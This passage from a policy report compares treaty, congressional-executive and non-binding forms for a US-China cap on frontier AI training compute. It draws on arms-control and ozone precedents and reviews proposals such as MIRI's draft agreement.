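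| Montreal Protocol, 1987: cut, and later end, production of chemicals that destroy ozone | Treaty | Yearly reports, a compliance committee and measurements of the air | States ended nearly all production of the main chemicals |
| Presidential nuclear initiatives, 1991: withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons and destroy many of them | Separate public statements | No inspections | Both sides made deep cuts, but Russia probably did not finish |
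| Iran nuclear deal, 2015: limit nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions | Non-binding | International inspectors | Iran kept the main limits until 2019; the United States left in 2018 |

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention let other states complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The United States gave up its biological weapons under a decision President Nixon announced in 1969, before the convention existed. Nixon's advisers thought such weapons added little for a country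 that already had nuclear ones.

In September 1991, President Bush feared that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its short-range nuclear weapons. Without negotiating a treaty, he announced that the United States would withdraw its own from ground forces and ships, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. President Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar steps, whereas the two countries had needed about nine years to negotiate a treaty on long-range weapons. Bush reported in July 1992 that the American withdrawals were complete. Russia also removed thousands of weapons, but American officials later said that it had not done everything it promised for its ground forces. Nobody outside Russia could verify whether it had, because there were no inspections or agreed starting figures.

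The Helsinki Final Act called for 21 days' notice of military exercises with more than 25,000 troops. States mostly gave it, although the Soviet Union left out the number of troops when it announced a very large exercise in 1981. Giving notice took little effort and protected everyone against a surprise attack. The Act's human rights promises threatened communist rule, and communist governments broke them. The physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow in 1976 to monitor whether those promises were kept, and Soviet police arrested him the next year.

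Even so, the political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that the Helsinki Final Act helped end communist rule, because it gave dissidents a standard their own governments had accepted and let foreign governments raise violations at each review meeting. It's hard to credit the non-binding text alone, because Charter 77, the best-known dissident statement in Czechoslovakia, also relied on two binding human rights treaties.

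Iran had more to lose by cheating, because the non-binding 2015 deal combined inspections with relief from sanctions. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported repeatedly that Iran was keeping to the main limits, although Iran twice held slightly too much heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors. The inspectors also relied on a binding agreement between Iran and the agency under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

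Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year after the United States left the deal. In July 2019 it exceeded the caps on its uranium stockpile and on its enrichment level, which the deal set at 3.67 per cent. By June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. If the deal had been a treaty, Iran would probably have gained only a few months' notice of the American exit.

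The Montreal Protocol is the best case for binding rules, but countries also had other reasons to join and comply. Parties restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from the early 1990s a fund paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. When Russia missed a deadline in 1996, the other parties agreed on a plan and outside money to help it close its factories. Chemical companies could also sell the substitutes. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries had begun cutting production before the protocol required it, so part of its success was again due to selection.

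The protocol's reporting system did not catch its most serious known violation. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen since about 2012. Other researchers later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Compute limits would need some equivalent of those air measurements, because a government that hides a training run will not include it in its yearly report.

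The Biological Weapons Convention failed where nobody could inspect, and the non-binding Iran nuclear deal held for as long as both sides benefited from it and inspectors could check compliance. Mutual benefit and verification explain these outcomes better than legal form does. A treaty can still help create both conditions, for example by giving inspectors a right of entry that outlasts the government that granted it.

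### What governments and companies have done about AI

Governments have kept some of the promises in the AI summit declarations, especially the easy ones. Within about a year of the Bletchley summit, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada had set up or announced institutes to study or test advanced AI. The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley appeared in full in January 2025, with a second edition in February 2026.

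The declaration did not cause all of this, since the British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced his country's institute a week before the summit opened. Governments could also change course freely. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute to stress security rather than safety, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The ministers made slower progress on their harder task from Seoul, deciding when a model's risks become severe. They meant to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. Outsiders cannot check some other promises from public evidence, including the commitment by the United States and China to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, which President Biden and President Xi affirmed in 2024.

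Researchers have looked more closely at companies. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including commitments to test their models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the scores measure disclosure, a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero.

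The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, due before the Paris summit, are easier to check because anyone can see whether a company has published one. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had made the promise. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored those 12 frameworks between 8 and 35 per cent on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the Seoul text set a lower standard than SaferAI did.

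Vague wording makes some alleged breaches hard to judge. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing details of the safety tests at the same time. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The Seoul commitments called for public transparency but did not require a report on the day of release.

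These results do not reliably predict how states would treat a non-binding agreement on AI. Companies compete for customers and investors, and their governments can regulate them if they behave badly. States have no government above them, but they can retaliate against one another in ways that companies cannot, for instance by restricting trade or resuming a weapons programme. The company studies also did not compare voluntary commitments with binding ones, so they cannot show whether the same companies would have done more under a legal duty. The studies are most clearly useful for drafting agreements, because they show which commitments outsiders can check. Researchers could quickly count published frameworks, but they still cannot tell which companies protect their model weights.

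## Which legal form would suit a limit on frontier AI?

To limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, governments would have to agree on a cap, let someone check compliance, decide who may change the cap and settle how a state can leave. They can give each part of the agreement a different legal form, and probably should, because a promise to exchange warnings needs much less legal backing than a promise to let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

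### Why states choose one form over another

The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that governments avoid treaties when they want to act quickly, skip ratification, avoid publicity or be able to change a deal easily later. One of his cases was the secret bargain that helped end the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. Robert Kennedy, the President's brother and Attorney General, assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within a few months, but he handed back a Soviet letter that put the promise in writing. In Lipson's account, governments choose treaties when they want other states to believe a promise, because a public, formal commitment puts more of their reputation at stake.

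Speed and easy revision matter a great deal for AI. Secrecy matters less, because a government cannot require companies to obtain a licence under a rule it keeps secret from them. Where secrecy would help, such as for the locations of military data centres, a treaty can provide it. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, came with a classified agreement on where each side kept its weapons.

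Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal proposed in 2000 to compare agreements by their obligation (whether the text binds), precision (how exactly it states what to do) and delegation (how far it lets outsiders, such as judges, interpret and apply it). They call law "hard" when it is strong on all three. The binding version of the training limit is hard law by this test, because it uses the words "shall ensure", gives a figure of 10²⁷ operations and provides for arbitrators. Abbott and Snidal think governments give up the most independence through delegation, because outsiders may decide against them on a question nobody foresaw. They also see good reasons for softer terms when states are unsure how a rule will affect them, since such terms let states learn before committing fully.

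That uncertainty exists for AI, since nobody knows how capable a model trained with 10²⁷ operations will be in three years. But learning from experience works only if early mistakes can be reversed, and many supporters of a limit on frontier AI want one because they fear an irreversible mistake.

Kal Raustiala, a law professor, objected in 2005 to placing agreements on a single scale from soft to hard. He argued that an agreement either binds or does not, and that how much it demands and how the parties monitor and enforce it are separate decisions. Bargaining still links these decisions, because governments may accept a binding text only after weakening its demands or its monitoring. Binding force alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing between proposed limits on frontier AI. A treaty that capped training at 10³⁰ operations would bind its parties but probably restrain nobody for years.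 A non-binding declaration with a cap of 10²⁵ would, if governments kept it, stop the leading developers from training new flagship models.

### Mixed designs

The Paris Agreement on climate change is legally binding, but its obligations are weak. Each party "shall" submit an emissions target every five years and report on its emissions, but missing the target does not in itself break the treaty. This let President Obama join in 2016 by executive agreement, on the argument that existing law already allowed the United States to carry out the binding parts. Even the binding parts have had mixed results. According to Finke, only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their new targets by September 2025, seven months after the February deadline.

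An AI treaty on this model would let each state choose a ceiling for its developers, but require it to publish that ceiling and report its largest training runs. Governments could probably agree to this fairly soon. But a country whose rival picks a higher ceiling has a reason to raise its own, so the published ceilings might track the race between states without slowing it.

Negotiators could also leave the cap as a political commitment but make a legally binding agreement to admit inspectors. Inspectors need definite legal rights, such as entry to a site and protection from arrest. Rivals that have little trust in each other's promises might still trust the inspectors' measurements, and either could openly abandon the cap if those measurements alarmed it.

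A *framework convention* is a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas (2024) examine whether this method could work for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), explains that the two fear separate treaties on separate AI problems would produce a fragmented body of law. To keep a convention from being too vague, Villalobos and Maas would list the likely protocols at the start, with timetables for negotiating them, and would reward members with market access or a share of AI's benefits.

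*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* recommends nearly the opposite: separate regimes for distinct problems, beginning with armed conflict. A narrower subject gives governments less to bargain over. That advice looks better for a compute limit, mainly because the second step of a framework convention can take so long. States followed the ozone convention with the Montreal Protocol in two years. But after the 1992 climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol's emission limits did not come into force until 2005, and the United States never joined them.

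Finke keeps the two steps but changes their order. States would impose the cap immediately and decide later when to relax it. He reasons that ozone depletion was slow enough for governments to begin with research, whereas AI development is fast and accelerating. His version also avoids a dispute that could delay the negotiation, since governments could agree to stop for a while without first agreeing on what would make advanced AI safe.

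### What the AI proposals contain

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would allow developers to train models above a compute threshold only under close supervision. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine each model during training, with access to its internal workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to pause training. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, and would need both the United States and China.

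It would also need a rule for disagreements between the institutes. If the American institute cleared an American model and its Chinese counterpart objected, someone would have to decide whether training could continue, but the listed provisions leave final responsibility for enforcement with each state.

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ operations, in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. The highest is ten thousand times the lowest. Supporters of a limit therefore disagree much more about the number than about the method, so there is good reason to put it in an annex that states can change.

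MIRI's draft agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit in this report's example. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as many operations as the draft would allow. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing before it started. Smaller runs would need no permission.

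Most of the draft's verification depends on knowing where the chips are. Each country would have to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities within 120 days of entry into force. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The draft also restricts research that would make training much cheaper. To check compliance with this restriction, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

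The draft provides for challenge inspections, which a country can request if it suspects another of cheating. A council initially made up of the United States and China would approve them. The council decides most matters by consensus, so the inspection rules would have to stop either country from vetoing an inspection of itself.

MIRI's draft and Finke's proposal differ most on how the limit would end. MIRI's limit would last indefinitely, until researchers had, for example, a several-year record of solving problems in controlling AI. Finke's would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the term by two years. A deadlock would therefore keep MIRI's limit in place but presumably let Finke's lapse. Finke himself warns that developers who expected a limit to expire could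 spend its last months preparing for a burst of training.

They also differ on notice of withdrawal, with MIRI's draft requiring twelve months and Finke's proposal four. Finke chose four because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building one. If no outsider could catch up, he would omit the withdrawal clause. His reasoning is sound for threats from outside, but between the United States and China, notice is also a warning to the other side, and a year's warning is more useful than four months'.

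*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built to follow instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty. Other governments would then have less need to monitor how the agents were used, and such monitoring could expose military secrets. The idea suits rules about use, such as a ban on attacking another country's power grid. It would do less for a training cap, because it focuses on agents that governments deploy, and private companies train most of the leading models. Other governments would still have to confirm that a government was using only treaty-following agents.

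### The case for non-binding steps first

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) regard technology leaders' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal work. Urgency can also be an argument for postponing treaties.

Scholefield and colleagues summarise an argument by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who expect near-term progress to come from declarations and shared norms. Their reasons are the rivalry between the United States and China, the different regulatory approaches of those two and the European Union, and the slow work of negotiating and ratifying treaties. They hope that non-binding agreements will lead to stronger ones. Huw Roberts and colleagues would add an expert body to identify goals that existing organisations share. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, makes the more limited case that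 governments need emergency channels to keep an AI accident from escalating, because a comprehensive agreement could take years.

Lee is right about a hotline. Both governments want it to work, they will need to change its procedures often, and a court could not help if one of them failed to answer a call.

Supporters of a treaty have sometimes made the case for a non-binding agreement look stronger by leaving out details. The Institute for Law & AI noted that none of the calls for binding controls it described, including one from Pope Francis, came with a detailed proposal, while work on non-binding standards was well advanced. MIRI's draft supplies much of the missing detail. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* argues that governments do not need the exact rules before they start, because countries with clear and largely shared goals end up negotiating strong treaties. That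 may be true, but it is not obvious that the United States and China share the relevant goal, since each may want to be ahead of the other even if both fear an AI system that nobody can control.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Scholefield and colleagues would begin with audits, incident reports and customer checks by cloud companies, none of which needs a treaty. MIRI also describes a staged plan that starts with transparency and confidence-building. Whether these early steps would lead to a treaty is still disputed. The voluntary guidelines on nuclear accidents became a treaty within months of Chernobyl, but three years of AI summits have not yet led to negotiations on a training limit.

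### What delay costs, and what binding form buys

MIRI's paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year as developers find better methods. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable models over time. If a treaty set the cap at 10²⁷ operations and took two years to ratify, then on its first day it would allow models that would have needed 9 × 10²⁷ operations when diplomats chose the number.

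The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the Senate did not consent until April 1997, and Congress did not pass the law to implement it until October 1998. At the same rate of improvement, an AI cap delayed that long would have loosened by a factor of about 550.

Ratification can be quick. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere entered into force just over two months after signature. The INF Treaty took less than six months, and New START took ten. In each case the President wanted the treaty and enough senators came to agree. Negotiating a treaty usually takes longer than ratifying it, and a non-binding text with the same inspections would need much of the same negotiation, so a declaration mostly saves the time spent on ratification.

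Non-binding agreements are easy to revise, but treaties can be too, which weakens this argument for non-binding form. Two governments can change a number in a declaration whenever they like. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can also vote by a special majority to tighten its limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every party six months after formal notice, without new ratification. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would hold for thirty days, after which the council would have to approve it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, think revisions could be necessary every couple of months.

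American law complicates this. In 2006, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The court treated the decision as an international political commitment because Congress had not made it domestic law. A US law on AI training would therefore need to require an agency to adopt new thresholds by regulation, and define the limits of the agency's authority.

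Supporters of binding form also say that it shows resolve and helps to get domestic laws passed. How strongly it shows resolve depends on what a government had to do to join. When a President persuades Congress to approve a limit, other countries learn that it has support beyond one administration. They learn less from approval by China's Standing Committee, since that approval follows the leadership's decision.

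A treaty can prompt domestic legislation, but its effect is limited. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliged the United States to pass an implementing law, and Congress still took eighteen months after ratification to do so. That law lets the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Congress also passed a law to carry out the non-binding scheme on conflict diamonds, so legislation does not require a treaty first. Domestic law would probably do more than a treaty to make a limit on AI companies last, since it could stay in force after the United States withdrew from the treaty.

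Verification may matter more than legal form, but the two are related. Satellites can detect a large data centre without anyone's consent, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. Inspectors would have to go inside to learn that, and an American company could turn Chinese inspectors away unless a law or contract gave them access. The US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by providing for search warrants when a site's owner refuses entry.

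### One US-China limit in three forms

The example here is an agreement between only the United States and China that sets a limit of 10²⁷ operations. Anything larger requires a licence, and each country carries out inspections in the other. The binding versions allow withdrawal on six months' notice and provide for arbitration. For every version, time is counted from when the negotiators have agreed on the text.

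The estimates in the table are based on the arms-control treaties above and on two agreements that Congress approved by ordinary legislation. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles took just over four months from signature to entry into force, and NAFTA took just over a year. The estimates assume that Congress is willing to approve the limit, which is doubtful at present.

| | Senate treaty | Congressional-executive agreement | Joint statement |
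|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect between the governments | 3 to 18 months (estimate) | 4 to 18 months (estimate) | On any date they choose, even the same day |
| American companies must obey | 1 to 3 years (estimate) | 6 months to 2 years (estimate) | 1 to 3 years if Congress later passes a law (estimate); otherwise never as a general rule |
| Source of power over companies | A separate Act of Congress | The Act that approves the agreement | Existing powers, such as export controls and federal contracts |
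| Inspection | A legal right between the two states; entry to private sites needs a separate Act | A legal right between the two states; the approving Act can also cover entry to private sites | By invitation; companies can refuse |
| Exit | Six months' notice | Six months' notice | Immediate |
| Response to a breach | Arbitration, suspension or countermeasures | The same | Protest, lawful retaliation or dropping the limit |

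A congressional-executive agreement suits a limit on frontier AI better than a Senate treaty, because the Act that approves it can also create the licence and let inspectors in. With a Senate treaty, the United States could be obliged to China to keep a limit that it did not yet have the power to impose on its own developers.

Only the governments' promises would take effect immediately under the joint statement, the option that looks fastest. China's leaders could probably order their developers to comply within weeks or months (an estimate), but the US President would have to wait for Congress, so Chinese companies might stop before American ones did. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for the limit to begin in both countries once both had licensing laws in force, and the statement would then lose most of its advantage in speed.

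A signed treaty could still be useful before it enters into force. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty on strategic weapons in 1979, but President Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it never entered into force. Both countries still kept largely to its limits until the United States deliberately exceeded one of them in 1986. They could do this because each could count most of the other's missiles and bombers from space. A compute limit has no equally good substitute for inspections on the ground.

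The two presidents could therefore announce the limit jointly, put into effect whatever parts their existing powers allow, and send Congress and the Standing Committee a binding agreement with the same numbers. But the announcement could satisfy everyone, and the legislation could then stall. An expiry date in the statement would keep up the pressure to legislate, but if Congress missed the date, there would be no limit.
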